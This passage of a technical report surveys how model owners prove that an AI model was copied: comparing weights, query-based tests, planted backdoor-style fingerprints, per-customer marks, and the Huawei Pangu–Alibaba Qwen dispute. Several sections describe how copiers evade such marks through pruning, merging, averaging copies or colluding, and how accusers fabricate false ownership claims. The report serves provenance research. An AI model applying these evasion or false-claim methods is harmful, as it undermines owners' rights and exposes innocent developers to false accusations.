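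A thief can defeat the basic version by shuffling the units after copying, although shuffling does not make false accusations more likely. Zhu and colleagues therefore offer a more robust version that uses two matrices in the same layer. A thief apparently has to reorder both in the same way to keep the model working, so the examiner matches the units once with each matrix and checks whether the two matchings agree. Unlike in the basic version, the p-values are not mathematically guaranteed to be valid. On 141 unrelated pairs, however, the results were spread out as valid p-values would be, and for every related pair they were almost zero. The robust version also worked on models of different sizes, identifying the layers of Llama 3.1-8B from which Meta had made the smaller Llama 3.2-3B.

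Neither version is meant to detect distillation, because Zhu and colleagues define a model as independent if its training started from its own random weights, even if its developer trained it entirely on the other model's answers.

### The dispute over Pangu and Qwen

The most public accusation based on a comparison of weights used a simpler statistic and had no controls of this kind. In July 2025 a group calling itself the Honest AGI Community accused Huawei of building its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Huawei had presented Pangu as its own work, trained on 13 trillion tokens. Pangu is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only a few of its many parallel sub-networks for each token. Qwen2.5-14B is an ordinary dense model, but a developer can turn a dense model into a mixture of experts by duplicating parts of it and training further, a process called upcycling.

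In *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025) examined the four matrices in each layer that control attention, the step in which a model relates each token to others in the text. For each matrix, they calculated the standard deviation, a measure of how widely its numbers spread around their average. This gave four curves per model, each with one point per layer. They rescaled the curves to the same average and spread, then calculated the correlation between the matching curves of two models.

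For Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B, the four correlations were 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973, an average of 0.927. Most other pairs among the twelve models fell between 0.3 and 0.7, although pairs within the Qwen family reached 0.9. As a check, Yoon and colleagues plotted the curves of several models with known parents, including a Qwen mixture-of-experts model that Alibaba had made by upcycling, and found that the curves had changed little from their parents'. Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B also had similar feed-forward layers, which is where upcycling does most of its duplication.

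Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab, which developed Pangu, denied the accusation within days, saying it had not built the model by further training another company's model.

Similar designs might also produce similar curves, since Yoon and colleagues write that the curves reflect a model's architecture as well as its training history. If Huawei had chosen layers shaped much like Alibaba's and trained them in much the same way, some of the agreement would appear without copying. The missing control is a model with Qwen2.5-14B's design that somebody else trained from scratch. Without that control, nobody can say whether 0.927 is extraordinary or only rather high for two independent models of that design. The Qwen pairs at 0.9 suggest that models with a common recipe can come close to that figure.

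The correlation is less impressive than the number of layers makes it look. Each curve has only a few dozen points, and neighbouring points tend to be close together. Yoon and colleagues rely on this smoothness when they stretch one curve to compare models of different depths. Two smooth curves that both rise towards the end will correlate strongly even if they share nothing else. Yoon and colleagues also have to explain why Pangu has a different tokenizer from Qwen. They suggest that Huawei may have started the unmatched tokens from random values, but this is a guess.

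The statistic has some value as a general test. *From Textual Outputs to Probabilistic Signatures* reports that it detected between 83% and 92% of derived models with the threshold set at 3% false alarms. The resemblance was therefore good reason to examine Pangu more closely, but it did not prove copying. Since both companies had published their weights, anyone could have checked further by matching individual units, as in Zhu and colleagues' more robust test. If whole layers of Pangu had matched Qwen's unit by unit, similar design would have been a very poor explanation.

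### Tests that use only questions and answers

The firm in the hypothetical case cannot match units while it has access only to the rival's app. It can compare the two models' answers, but Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* that independent models with similar training data can behave more alike than a model and its descendant. The examiner therefore needs more specific evidence than a general resemblance.

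*From Textual Outputs to Probabilistic Signatures* (November 2026) describes a test that uses 3 to 20 questions and requires only the text of the suspect model's answers. The examiner feeds each answer into the owner's model and up to three public reference models, and records the probability each model gives to every successive token. These probability patterns vary less between attempts than the wording of the answers does. The examiner then uses a small neural network, trained to recognise each model's pattern, to score how much closer the suspect is to the owner's model than to the reference models.

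At a 3% false alarm rate, the test caught 69% of the models derived from Qwen3-8B with 3 questions and 89% with 20. It caught only 54% of those derived from Llama 3.1-8B. Further training and merging, the changes a competitor would be most likely to make, both lowered the scores. *SetPrint* (2026), also from November, compares how the two models' responses change when the examiner alters the questions. It did better on the public benchmark LeaFBench than the methods its developers tested it against.

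*KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, May 2026, revised September 2026) compares models at the limits of their knowledge. All good models know the height of Everest, and none gives a steady answer about very obscure facts. In between are questions, perhaps about the length of a minor river, to which a model consistently gives the same number, often a wrong one. On such questions, the four models examined most closely repeated their recorded answers 84% to 93% of the time, while other models matched those answers only 44% to 79% of the time.

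The test needs between 105 and 681 of these questions, depending on the model, but doesn't need probabilities. The examiner first measures how often the genuine model departs from its own recorded answers, then checks whether the suspect service departs from those answers significantly more often. Claude Opus 4.6 departed from its recorded answers on 4.3% of its questions, while one reseller's service under that name did so on 47.9%. In controlled trials, Fang and colleagues detected all 155 substitutions in which a model in the same price class or a cheaper one replaced the genuine model, and raised no false alarm in 16 trials with the genuine model. One audit of GPT-6 Astra, the most expensive model they tried, cost about $0.67, not counting the preparation of the questions.

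*KBF* is meant to catch resellers who advertise one model and deliver another, which helps an owner whose licensee sells a different model under the owner's name. It is less suited to finding a hidden copy, because a pass means only that the examiner found too few differences to reject the claimed identity. A real copy might also fail if the thief's further training changed enough of its answers. Still, if an unnamed service repeated hundreds of the unusual wrong numbers that the owner's model gives, the owner would have good reason to investigate.

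Of the query tests, the one by Kuditipudi and colleagues has the strongest statistical argument and is also the most demanding. It relies on the fact that a language model memorizes text from late in its training slightly better than text from early on. Developers usually shuffle their training data, so the order of the passages is random and private to one training run. If a suspect model gives higher probabilities to passages that came later in the owner's training run, it very probably has some connection with that run. An independent model's probabilities should not follow that order, even if its developer used exactly the same texts. As with the shuffled units, the owner knows how often chance alone would produce the result.

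The correlation between a passage's place in the training order and its probability was typically only 0.001 to 0.1, so the examiner needs many passages. Kuditipudi and colleagues used 100,000 tokens for models derived from Pythia, or about 1,600 passages of 64 tokens each, and 5 million tokens for models derived from OLMo. Comparing the suspect's probabilities with those of an unrelated model reduced the amount of text needed to about a tenth. The test works best if the service reveals its output probabilities. If it returns only text, the examiner can estimate the probabilities from the answers, and one query per estimate was enough to get low p-values.

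The test gave a p-value of about 1 in 100 million or lower for all but six of more than 40 models with further training. Three of the weakest results came from models that had become much worse at predicting ordinary text, so they had lost quality in escaping the test. The test also showed that the developers of one widely used Pythia model had almost certainly trained it on the version of the data with duplicates, although its documentation listed the version without them.

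The owner can run this test only if it kept the order of its training data, and it must disclose at least part of that order to convince anyone else. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest revealing only the order of the Wikipedia articles, for example. The test might help the firm in the hypothetical case even if the firm and its rival had both started from the same public model. The test can use the order of a single phase of training, so the firm could try it on the medical texts it added itself, whose order the rival would not share. It is uncertain whether a small collection would leave a strong enough trace.

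Sometimes the owner has only text, such as the posts of a suspected bot, and cannot question the model behind it. One version of the method counts phrases that the posts share with early and late training data, and it needs several hundred thousand tokens. In another, the owner repeats the last part of the original model's training several times with the data in a new order, then checks whether the original predicts the posts better than the retrained versions do. With small models this worked on 320 tokens, but it failed after the other side had trained the model further on as little as 1% of the original amount of data.

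### Private training images as evidence

An owner can also identify an image model by its training data, and can keep the relevant part of that data secret for this purpose. In August 2026, *Membership is Ownership* described such a test for diffusion models, which learn to make images by removing random noise from them. The threats it considers include theft by insiders, and a judge or court that can run both sides' models carries out the test.

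The owner keeps some of its training images unpublished (5,000 out of 50,000 in one experiment). The examiner adds noise to each unpublished image, has the suspect model restore it, and measures the error. The examiner repeats this at 50 levels of noise because a single attempt is unreliable. Models usually restore images from their own training data more accurately than new ones, so the examiner sets a threshold that only one unfamiliar image in 1,000 should pass. About five of the 5,000 images should then pass with a model that had never seen them, but 75%, or about 3,800, passed with the owner's model. The court would accept the claim only if the suspect model's count would occur by chance less than once in a million times and the owner's model also restored the images much better than public models did.

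The signal survived two kinds of further training and random noise added to the weights. At a stricter threshold of one in 10,000, the original passed on 63% of the images and the altered copies on 61% to 68%. Preparing the thresholds took about 100 hours on one graphics processor. After that, testing a suspect model takes about 11 minutes.

One apparent weakness in the design is that the examiner compares the owner's model, but not the suspect, with public models. An unusually good independent model might restore every image accurately, including the reserved ones, and so pass too often. Testing the suspect on similar images that neither side had used would show whether it restores the reserved ones more accurately.

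The method also depends on the thief not having the reserved images. The researchers calculate that nobody could guess which images the owner picked, even with access to the whole training set. But an insider who can copy the model may also be able to copy the list of reserved images. Anyone who has those images could train an unrelated model on them and make it look like a copy.

Distillation defeated the test. The researchers generated 50,000 images with the stolen model and trained a new model on them from scratch. The new model did no better on the reserved images than on unfamiliar ones, so the test rejected the owner's claim.

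## Experiments with identifying marks planted before release

An owner can plant a mark in a model before release and later check for it through an ordinary app. The owner then doesn't have to rely on traits that training happens to leave in the model.

### Early planted marks

In 2017 Uchida and colleagues hid a message in the weights of an image classifier, which sorts pictures into categories. They trained it so that multiplying the weights of one layer by a secret table of numbers gave a chosen string of ones and zeros. An owner needed the suspect model's weights to read the message. In 2018 Adi and colleagues hid a mark in the model's behaviour instead. They trained a classifier to give chosen wrong labels to a set of abstract pictures, so anyone who could submit pictures to a suspect model could check for the mark. A hidden response of this kind is called a backdoor, which attackers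 also use to sabotage models. *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (Nasery, Hayase and colleagues, 2025) credits Adi's group and two others from the same year with first using backdoors to identify a model.

Instructional Fingerprinting, which Jiashu Xu and colleagues published in 2024, brought the idea to large language models. The owner trains the model to answer eight strings of gibberish with the same gibberish reply. Ordinary use rarely disturbs this pairing, but a thief can easily filter out gibberish. *Hey, That's My Model! Introducing Chain & Hash, An LLM Fingerprinting Technique* (Russinovich, Cai and Salem, 2024) describes a Microsoft team's attempt to fix this and other weaknesses that same year.

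### How an owner plants and checks a mark

Suppose the firm in the hypothetical case uses Chain & Hash before it sends its clinical model to the software vendor. The firm writes ten coherent questions that nobody is likely to ask, for example whether a lighthouse keeper with gout may eat pickled samphire. It also lists 256 short replies, such as "Sure" and "Without a doubt".

The firm uses a hash function to pick the reply to each question instead of choosing it itself. A hash function is a standard formula that turns any text into a number that nobody can predict without running it. For each question, the firm enters that question, followed by all ten questions and the whole list of replies. The last part of the result is a number from 0 to 255, which determines the reply. Changing one word in one question produces a new set of replies for all ten. This makes it hard for anyone to look at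 a stranger's model first and then make up questions that fit its answers.

The firm then trains the model on the ten pairs. It repeats each question under many different standing instructions, such as an order to begin every answer with a certain word, because a licensee may set up its app in ways the firm can't foresee. It also puts random tokens before and after the questions. To keep the rest of the model's behaviour unchanged, it mixes in other questions, some on nearly the same subjects, paired with the model's original answers. Training stops when the model gives every assigned reply with at least 90% probability. Training took Russinovich and colleagues between 8 minutes and 10 hours on eight processors.

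Before release, the firm should record the questions, the list of replies and the hash function, and leave a sealed copy with somebody who can later confirm the date. It should also ask several unrelated models the same questions to see how often they give the assigned replies by chance.

A year later, the firm types the ten questions into the rival's app and counts the answers that begin with the assigned reply. Russinovich and colleagues treat two such answers as enough to identify the model. If the rival only distilled the model, the firm will probably find none, because the rival had no reason to collect answers about lighthouse keepers.

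Once the firm shows a question to a court or to the rival, the rival can block it. Nasery and colleagues therefore advise owners to assume the worst case, that each question becomes public after one use, which is a reason to plant far more than ten.

### The chance of an accidental match

An unrelated model might give some of the assigned replies by luck. If its chance of doing so is 1/256 for each question, the probability of at least 4 matches in 10 is

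P = Σ C(10, k) × (1/256)^k × (255/256)^(10−k), for k = 4 to 10

Here C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose k questions out of ten. Almost all of the sum comes from the first term, which is the probability of exactly four matches. There are 210 ways to choose the four questions, and each has a probability of about 1 in 4.4 billion. The total is about 0.000000048, or about 5 in 100 million.

This calculation assumes that the questions are independent, so that a match on one doesn't make a match on another more likely. The hash function helps because it assigns each reply separately. An app that answered "Sure" to everything would match only on the questions to which the function had assigned "Sure". If the firm had instead chosen a single reply from the list for all ten questions, an unrelated model that habitually gave one of the listed replies would have a 1 in 256 chance of matching on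 all ten. Instructional Fingerprinting can use a single reply only because that reply is gibberish no ordinary model would produce.

The figure of 1/256 is also only an estimate, because the rival's model can answer in any words and was not trained on the list. Russinovich and colleagues measured the probability of the assigned replies in models without the mark and found it to be below 1 in 1,000. At that rate, they calculated, their rule of two matches would wrongly identify an unrelated model about 4.5 times in 100,000. At 1/256, the same rule would be wrong about once in 1,500 tests, which is a rather high error rate for an accusation of theft.

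Requiring four matches makes false alarms much rarer but misses more real copies. Suppose the rival's further training has weakened the mark so that the copy gives each assigned reply only 30% of the time. It would then have an 85% chance of giving at least two of the ten replies, but only a 35% chance of giving at least four. More questions would help with both problems. If the firm had planted 100 and required ten matches, the weakened copy would almost certainly reach ten, and an unrelated model would do so about once in 100 billion tests.

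### Marks without fixed replies

Several later designs do without a fixed reply. *CTCC* (2025) still uses one, but a contradiction triggers it, as when a user writes that they don't like drinking water and later that they drank three bottles of it. *CTCC* points out that the owner can write new contradictions after the old ones become known.

Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks*, spread the mark over everything the model writes on one subject or in one language. In their main experiments they used French. Each time the model is about to write a token, a secret key and the preceding token divide the vocabulary into a green quarter and a red remainder. The researchers trained the model to favour green tokens in French and to write as before in other languages. Someone with the key can ask the suspect model questions in French,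 join up the answers and count the green tokens:

z = (G − L/4) / √(3L/16)

L is the number of tokens and G is the number of green ones. The numerator is the number of green tokens beyond what an unmarked model would be expected to produce, and the denominator is the typical size of chance variation. In 100,000 tokens, an unmarked model should produce about 25,000 green ones, give or take 137. A z of 4 requires 25,548, or 25.5% of the text instead of 25%. An unmarked model would reach that score in about 3 in 100,000 tests. An examiner who collects enough text can therefore detect even a very weak preference for green tokens. Gloaguen and colleagues used 1,000 questions, with up to 200 tokens per answer.

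*EverTracer* (Xu, Han and Xing, 2025) uses the model's memory of ordinary writing. The owner trains the model on 100 news texts. A model tends to give a higher probability to a text it was trained on than to versions of that text with some words replaced. The examiner measures this difference in the suspect model and subtracts the difference in a reference model that the owner trained on similar texts. At a threshold that 5% of texts outside the training data would pass, 97% to 100% of the news texts passed on marked models that nobody had since altered. The method resembles the test with private training images. It needs the suspect model's output probabilities, which the rival's app doesn't reveal.

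*ForgetMark* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite approach and makes the model forget. The researchers picked 100 questions that the model answered confidently and trained it until its original answers became very improbable. The examiner then checks whether the suspect model has the same gaps. However, a missing answer seems weaker evidence than an odd one. The text-only version of the test counts a success when the suspect's answer shares almost no words with the original, so the rival's app might test positive simply because it refuses to discuss anything except medicine. Xu and colleagues set their thresholds so that the unmarked models they tried raised almost no false alarms, but that result may not apply to an app that refuses the questions.

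*KinGuard* (Xu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) marks a model by training it on more than 300 short secret texts that describe the jobs, habits and relationships of six invented members of two families. The examiner gives the suspect model the first half of each text and measures how closely its continuation resembles the second half. The score is the probability that a family text gets a closer match than a text the model never studied. Chance would give 50%, and a model without the mark scored 55%. These percentages therefore can't be compared with those of Chain & Hash, where an unmarked model scores close to zero.

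### What survives further training, compression and merging

The rival in the hypothetical case would probably train the model further on its own medical data. Russinovich and colleagues tested something similar by training a marked Llama 3 model on a large collection of patient-doctor conversations. Afterwards, an examiner using secret questions in natural English needed at most two attempts per test to be 99% sure of getting two assigned replies. With gibberish questions, the examiner needed up to 25 attempts.

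ForgetMark faded as training continued, since new training can teach the model the missing answers again. Its questions succeeded 87% of the time after 1,000 steps of training, 61% after 5,000 and 23% after 20,000. KinGuard scored between 62% and 100%, depending on the model and the training data. The lowest score, from Llama 2, is not much above the unmarked model's 55%, so it would be weak evidence in court. Gloaguen and colleagues detected the French mark in all five attempts after every kind of further training they tried, including training on French conversations.

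Compression was less of a problem when it only stored the weights with fewer digits, as in the leaked Mistral file, which also carried a mark. Chain & Hash replies lost at most 2.5% of their probability with 8-bit weights, and the CTCC mark worked every time with 8-bit and 4-bit weights. Pruning, which sets some weights to zero, did more damage. After pruning half the weights, Gloaguen and colleagues could still detect the French mark, but could no longer detect Instructional Fingerprinting or the marks of Nasery and colleagues in any of three models.

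Merging a marked model with an unmarked one can dilute the mark. Nasery and colleagues put 1,024 secret questions into a Llama 3.1 model and averaged it in equal parts with Meta's chat version. The merged model still gave about 61% of the planted replies, but only about 10% when the marked model contributed a fifth of the mixture. ForgetMark's success rate did not fall in an equal mixture, but when the marked model contributed only a tenth, the rate was 2% with one merging method and 100% with another. KinGuard's success rate stayed near 100% in every mixture with a mathematics model. Gloaguen and colleagues compared the French mark with older ones in 25 situations, none of which involved merging.

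These groups report conflicting results for each other's methods. Chain & Hash survived two rounds of further training in its inventors' own experiments, but in the KinGuard experiments it disappeared completely from Llama 2 and Llama 3 after one round. Nasery and colleagues planted 8,192 questions and found that over 60% of the replies survived training on Alpaca, a popular set of instructions and answers. Gloaguen and colleagues planted 1,024 marks of the same kind in three models and could not detect them in any of the models after training on Alpaca. Russinovich and colleagues tested Nasery and colleagues' method and found that the planted replies appeared less than 10% of the time when the model had instructions such as to talk like a pirate. An optional setting raised this to about 90%, but the model then followed its instructions less reliably in ordinary use.

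The groups used different models, training settings and rules for what counts as detection, and each had more experience with its own method than with the others it tested. An owner would therefore learn more from planting a mark in its own model and testing whether the mark survives further training, compression and merging than from the published rankings.

### The cost to ordinary performance

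Most of these researchers checked for damage using standard tests with right answers, and found little damage. Chain & Hash changed most scores by a few percent or less, although one model's mathematics score fell by 6%. ForgetMark lowered average accuracy on 18 tests from 0.640 to 0.631 with 100 forgotten questions, and to about 0.593 with 200. Gloaguen and colleagues reported that the French mark lowered their largest model's accuracy on a set of French tests from 0.64 to 0.63.

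In October 2026, Hwang, Nasery and colleagues showed in *Language Model Fingerprinting Requires Rethinking Watermark Teachers* that such tests can miss serious damage. They reproduced the French mark in Llama 3.1 and asked the model to write stories in French. The stories' perplexity, a measure of how poorly another model predicts a text, rose from 4.63 to 28.27. A language model acting as judge scored them 3.73 out of 10, compared with 7.76 for the unmarked model's stories. Accuracy on the French tests fell only from 0.64 to 0.61. A model has far more chances to choose a strange word when writing a story than when answering a multiple-choice question.

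The problem came from the "teacher", the watermarked version of the original model that the marked model learns to imitate. The teacher raised the score of every green token, however unsuitable. If the next word should be "bread" or "cheese", it also made absurd green words more likely. Weakening the preference for green tokens helped only partly. At half the strength, perplexity was still more than double the original, and at a quarter, the mark was no longer reliably detectable.

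Hwang and colleagues therefore raised the scores only of green tokens that were already nearly as likely as the model's first choice. There are fewer such tokens, so each answer has a weaker signal, but an examiner can make up for this by collecting many answers. In two of the better settings, perplexity rose by only 2% and 4%, compared with 11% and 25% when they gave the same total preference to randomly chosen green tokens. The examiner needs the original unmarked model to work out which places in a text could have carried the signal, so the owner needs to have kept a copy.

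The firm would have to choose carefully which answers carry its mark. Any loss of quality from marking medical answers would affect its paying customers, and the firm couldn't detect a mark placed in French answers through an app that accepted only English.

### Whose copy leaked

If the firm has put the same mark in 100 customers' copies, it can't tell from a match which customer's copy the rival has. *ZK-Trace* (2026) treats proof of ownership, identification of the recipient and survival under alteration as three separate capabilities, and a mark can have one without the others.

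The firm can identify the recipient if it plants a different mark in each copy, for example a separate set of ten questions. With Chain & Hash, it would have to train every copy separately. *Hot-Swap MarkBoard* (2025) avoids this by building the marks as modules that the firm can swap for each user.

Liu, Shin and Wang (2026) use a similar idea in PPMoE, the scheme they present in *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*. Each customer gets a code such as 31020501, in which every digit is between 0 and 5. Each position in the code has a secret trigger, and the digit determines which of the model's sub-networks process that trigger. The owner trains one small set of extra weights for each possible digit at each position, which makes 48 sets for an eight-digit code. The owner can then mark a new customer's copy by adding the eight sets for that customer's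 code to the model's own weights, with no further training. Liu and colleagues identified the right customer in up to 100% of cases when they could read the weights, and in at least 98.8% when they had only the output probabilities.

With more recipients there are more chances of an accident. If the firm compares the rival's app with the marks of M recipients, and an unrelated model has a probability p of matching each one, the probability of at least one match is

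1 − (1 − p)^M

*Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023) uses this correction for marks in text. For the earlier rule of four matches in ten, p is about 5 in 100 million, so with 100 recipients the figure rises to about 5 in a million. If the firm also tested 1,000 different apps, its chance of wrongly linking at least one unrelated app to a customer would be about 1 in 200. If the firm already suspected the vendor from other evidence and tested only that vendor's mark on the rival's app, it would not need the correction.

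The correction doesn't cover the case in which the rival has the firm's model but the test points to the wrong customer. All the copies come from the same original, so if the original happens to give a reply assigned to customer 12, the other 99 customers' copies will probably give it too. The firm can check for this before release by asking every copy every customer's questions. With 100 customers and ten questions each, that takes 100,000 queries.

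### Recipients who combine their copies

Two customers who want to leak the model can compare their copies. If the copies answer a question differently, the customers may have found a mark, and the service they run on the leaked model can refuse to answer that question. If no two customers share a mark, this method lets them avoid every mark in their copies.

Nasery and colleagues solve this by giving customers overlapping sets of marks, which requires a model that can hold many marks. Their secret questions are in ordinary English, and the replies are sensible but slightly unusual, like "Deutsch" for the official language of Germany. To choose a reply, they rank the possible next tokens by probability, skip the most likely ones that together account for 80% of the probability, and pick one of the next three at random. The model needs only a small change to learn such a reply. They planted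 24,576 of these marks in a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters without a significant loss of performance, while earlier methods had planted at most about 100.

Because the replies are sensible, an unrelated model may well give some of them. The random choice among three tokens guarantees only that its chance is at most 1/3 per question, though the researchers found that for most unmarked models it was below 1/10 on most questions. The owner makes up for this with numbers. For M questions and a threshold of m matches, the probability of a false alarm is at most

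exp(−(2/M) × (m − M/3)²)

If the owner asks 1,024 questions and requires 512 matches, this is about 2 in 10 million billion billion, again assuming independence.

To guard against customers who work together to find the marks by comparing their copies, the owner puts each mark into a random selection of the copies. In one experiment, Nasery and colleagues simulated 2,048 copies and 2,048 marks. Each copy had a 24.3% chance of getting any given mark, so it carried about 500. Three customers working together would have about 29 marks in common (2,048 × 0.243³), and comparing their copies would not reveal these, because all three copies give the same reply. The owner asks all the questions and, for every mark that appears, gives a point to each customer whose copy carries it. The three would each get about 29 points, while an innocent customer would get about seven. In the simulations, the owner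 almost always identified at least one of the three when there were more than 2,048 marks.

The method isn't guaranteed to find all the cooperating customers. The number of marks needed grows very quickly with the size of the cooperating group, but only slowly with the total number of customers. Nasery and colleagues think large groups are unlikely, because a service that compares the answers of ten copies has to pay to run all ten.

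Customers can weaken the marks without that expense by averaging the weights of their copies into a single model. Rodríguez-Lois, Brau and colleagues (2026) studied this in *BlackCATT*, using image classifiers that several organisations had trained jointly, each on its own data. When they averaged two copies with different marks, the resulting model classified ordinary images about as well as before, but the marks were much weaker. The averaging required no data and hardly any computing power.

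The researchers use a scoring system called a Tardos code, which predates marks in AI models. Every customer's copy gets the same secret images, but the labels vary between copies. Matching the suspect model on a rare label is stronger evidence than matching it on a common one, so it earns a customer more points. If a fraction p of customers have the label that the suspect model gives, each of them gets √((1 − p)/p) points and everyone else loses √(p/(1 − p)). For a label held by 10% of customers, a match adds 3 points and a mismatch subtracts a third of a point. An innocent customer's score should average zero over many images. The owner sets the threshold for an accusation according to the risk of accusing an innocent customer that it is willing to accept.

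The code assumes that a combined model will give each secret image one of the labels that the cooperating customers' own copies give it. Averaged neural networks often give some other label, and the owner then learns nothing useful from that image. This usually causes the owner to miss the leak. Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues therefore account for such combinations when they train the marks, and they adjust the secret images during training. Liu and colleagues also use a Tardos code in PPMoE and report that it withstands averaging by groups up to a size that depends on the code's length and the number of customers.

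### What a recipient's mark cannot show

Even a perfect match identifies only the copy, not who leaked it. The mark is the same whether the vendor sold the file or a thief extracted it from the vendor's product, which Liu and colleagues also consider possible.

The firm could narrow the search by giving the vendor a differently marked copy for each server or team, which takes little extra work if the marks need no new training. A match would then point to one server, though not to any one of that server's administrators.

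Marks are least useful against the firm's own staff. An engineer who can make marked copies could leak one with a vendor's mark, which would make the vendor look responsible. An engineer with access to the unmarked original could leak that instead.

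## Tests of missed copies and false accusations

A test for copying can miss a real copy, so that the owner gives up a good claim, or it can flag an independently trained model, so that an innocent company faces a lawsuit. Researchers who invent a test usually measure both errors, but on models they picked themselves. Better evidence comes from people who ran many tests on the same collection of models, and from those who tried to make the tests fail.

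### Choosing a threshold

Most tests produce a score, and somebody has to decide how high it must be to count as a match. *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes how a judge might set that threshold for planted marks such as Adi and colleagues' abstract pictures with wrong labels. The judge trains several unrelated models and records how often each gives the chosen wrong labels. In one experiment the highest rate was 10%. The judge also trains copies of a marked model a little further and records the lowest rate among them, which was 48%.

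A threshold of 10% would let few thieves escape, but an unrelated model that the judge hadn't tried might well score 11%. Raising the threshold to 48% would protect unrelated models, but it would also clear a thief who trained the copy slightly longer than the judge did. Liu and colleagues think the average, 29%, is the most sensible choice, and that the judge should settle on it before anyone brings a claim.

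The share of copies a test catches means little on its own, because lowering the threshold for calling a model a copy never reduces that share and can lead to more false accusations. Researchers therefore often set the tests to make false accusations at the same rate, typically 1%, and compare how many copies each one catches.

### Eight tests on the same models

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) made such a comparison in *SoK*, using LeaFBench, a public collection of 149 model instances from seven families, with 1.1 to 14 billion parameters. It covers 13 techniques that developers apply to a model after its first training. Some instances are model files that people had trained further, merged or compressed. Others are unchanged files in a new setting, for example with different standing instructions or a set of documents to consult. The researchers chose 13 models as originals, paired each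 with all 149 instances and ran eight tests on the resulting 1,937 pairs.

| Test | Access | What the examiner compares | Copies caught at 1% false accusations |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDF | weights | spread of the attention weights in each layer | 99.2% |
| HuRef | weights | products of weight matrices | 94.3% |
| REEF | weights | internal responses to the same texts | 63.4% |
| Gradient | weights | how further training would adjust the weights | 37.4% |
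| MET | queries | statistical pattern of the answers | 35.6% |
| SEF | queries | average meaning of the answers | 28.2% |
| LLMmap | queries | answers to hand-picked questions | 25.3% |
| TRAP | queries | replies to prompts tailored to the original | 22.7% |

Yoon and colleagues used the PDF statistic to accuse Huawei of copying Qwen. Its score here gives their accusation some support, and is better than its result in *From Textual Outputs to Probabilistic Signatures*. But a collection with only seven families allows few comparisons between unrelated models with the same design, and the Pangu dispute depended on that kind of comparison.

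To see which changes made copies harder to tell from unrelated models, Shao and colleagues used AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen copy scores higher than a randomly chosen unrelated model. An AUC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. PDF and HuRef scored 1 for every original except the smallest, TinyLlama. Both fell to about 0.98 on models with full further training, as did HuRef on merged models. REEF fell from 0.99 on unaltered base models to about 0.85 on compressed and further-trained ones.

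The query tests were weak even on unaltered chat models, with AUCs of 0.63 to 0.76. After further training, the AUCs fell to between 0.51 and 0.62. New standing instructions and other changes of setting lowered them less. The query tests also did badly when the original was a base model, one that has not yet learned to follow instructions. With Gemma's base model as the original, LLMmap scored 0.26, so unrelated models usually looked more like the original than its own descendants did. Shao and colleagues think this is because base models give more random and varied answers.

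In LeaFBench, HuRef and PDF scored a perfect 1 on "distilled" models, but Shao and colleagues count such a model as a copy of the one whose weights it started from. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B therefore counts as a copy of Qwen, though it learned from the answers of DeepSeek's model. The perfect scores do not mean that an examiner can tell from a model's weights which model's answers it learned from.

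The other figure is plain accuracy, which was 84% for LLMmap and 82% for TRAP. Both are below the roughly 86% that an examiner would get by answering "unrelated" every time, because with seven families only about one pair in seven is related.

Query tests have since improved. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) uses multiple-choice questions on which the original model reliably picks a wrong answer that unrelated models rarely pick. With 40 questions, the test caught 87.8% of copies at a false accusation rate of 1%. Four older tests caught only 7% to 19%. The 770 model pairs tested included Qwen models with similar designs and training but separate origins.

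Much of that gap came from how the questions were formatted. Half of the originals were base models, which the researchers queried with raw text, but they sent the same questions to many of the suspects as chat messages. When every model received raw text, the best of the older tests caught 81.6% of the copies and Stemma caught 89.8%. An examiner who gets the format wrong may therefore miss more copies than one who uses the second-best test.

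A false accusation rate of 1% in this experiment means about seven mistakes in 672 pairs of unrelated models, all drawn from the same 56 models. This sample is too small to tell whether a stricter threshold would falsely flag one unrelated model in 1,000 or one in 100,000.

Zhang and colleagues also assume that the suspect does not try to evade detection. Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025), in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, showed that a malicious host could defeat ten recently proposed fingerprinting schemes while keeping the models useful. A test that finds no match is therefore weak evidence of innocence if the suspect had reason to expect testing.

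### When the owner is dishonest

In most of these experiments, only the suspect might be cheating. Liu and colleagues considered an accuser who invents evidence against a company that copied nothing.

The method relies on adversarial examples, which are images changed so slightly that a person still recognises the content but a model gives the wrong label. An image altered to fool one model often fools others trained for the same task. An honest owner registers, as its secret mark, images that only its own model and models derived from it will mislabel in a chosen way, but a dishonest owner can register images that nearly every model will mislabel that way. When a competitor releases a model, the dishonest owner can then falsely claim that it is a copy.

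The researchers tried this on Amazon Rekognition, a commercial service that detects facial features in photographs, without knowing its design or training data. They trained their own model on a public collection of celebrity faces, added two more models to make the trick more likely to work on Amazon's service, and altered 100 images. Amazon's service gave the registered wrong label to about 68% of them. The strictest threshold among the five schemes that count labels was 59%, so a judge who followed the rules of any of the five would have found that Amazon had stolen the model.

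That experiment had only two possible labels, which makes agreement easier. But on a set of images with ten categories, the false claims still matched on 69% to 94% of images when the accuser's and the suspect's models differed in both design and training data. Preparing the images took less than 20 minutes, not counting the time to train the accuser's own models. On the ten-category images, an accuser whose model was 75% accurate could also falsely claim a model that was 86% accurate.

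These were all image classifiers, and the accuser had training data similar to the suspect's. Liu and colleagues accept that false claims may not work against models trained on rare or private data, which might protect a company with its own clinical records. False claims can also work against language models. *SELF* (2025) describes one that exploits a version of HuRef whose result depends on the examiner's choice of inputs. Specially chosen inputs raised the similarity between a Llama 2 model and an unrelated Qwen model from 28% to 95%, although nobody had changed either model. Access to the weights therefore doesn't prevent false claims if the accuser also chooses the inputs.

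### Safeguards against false claims

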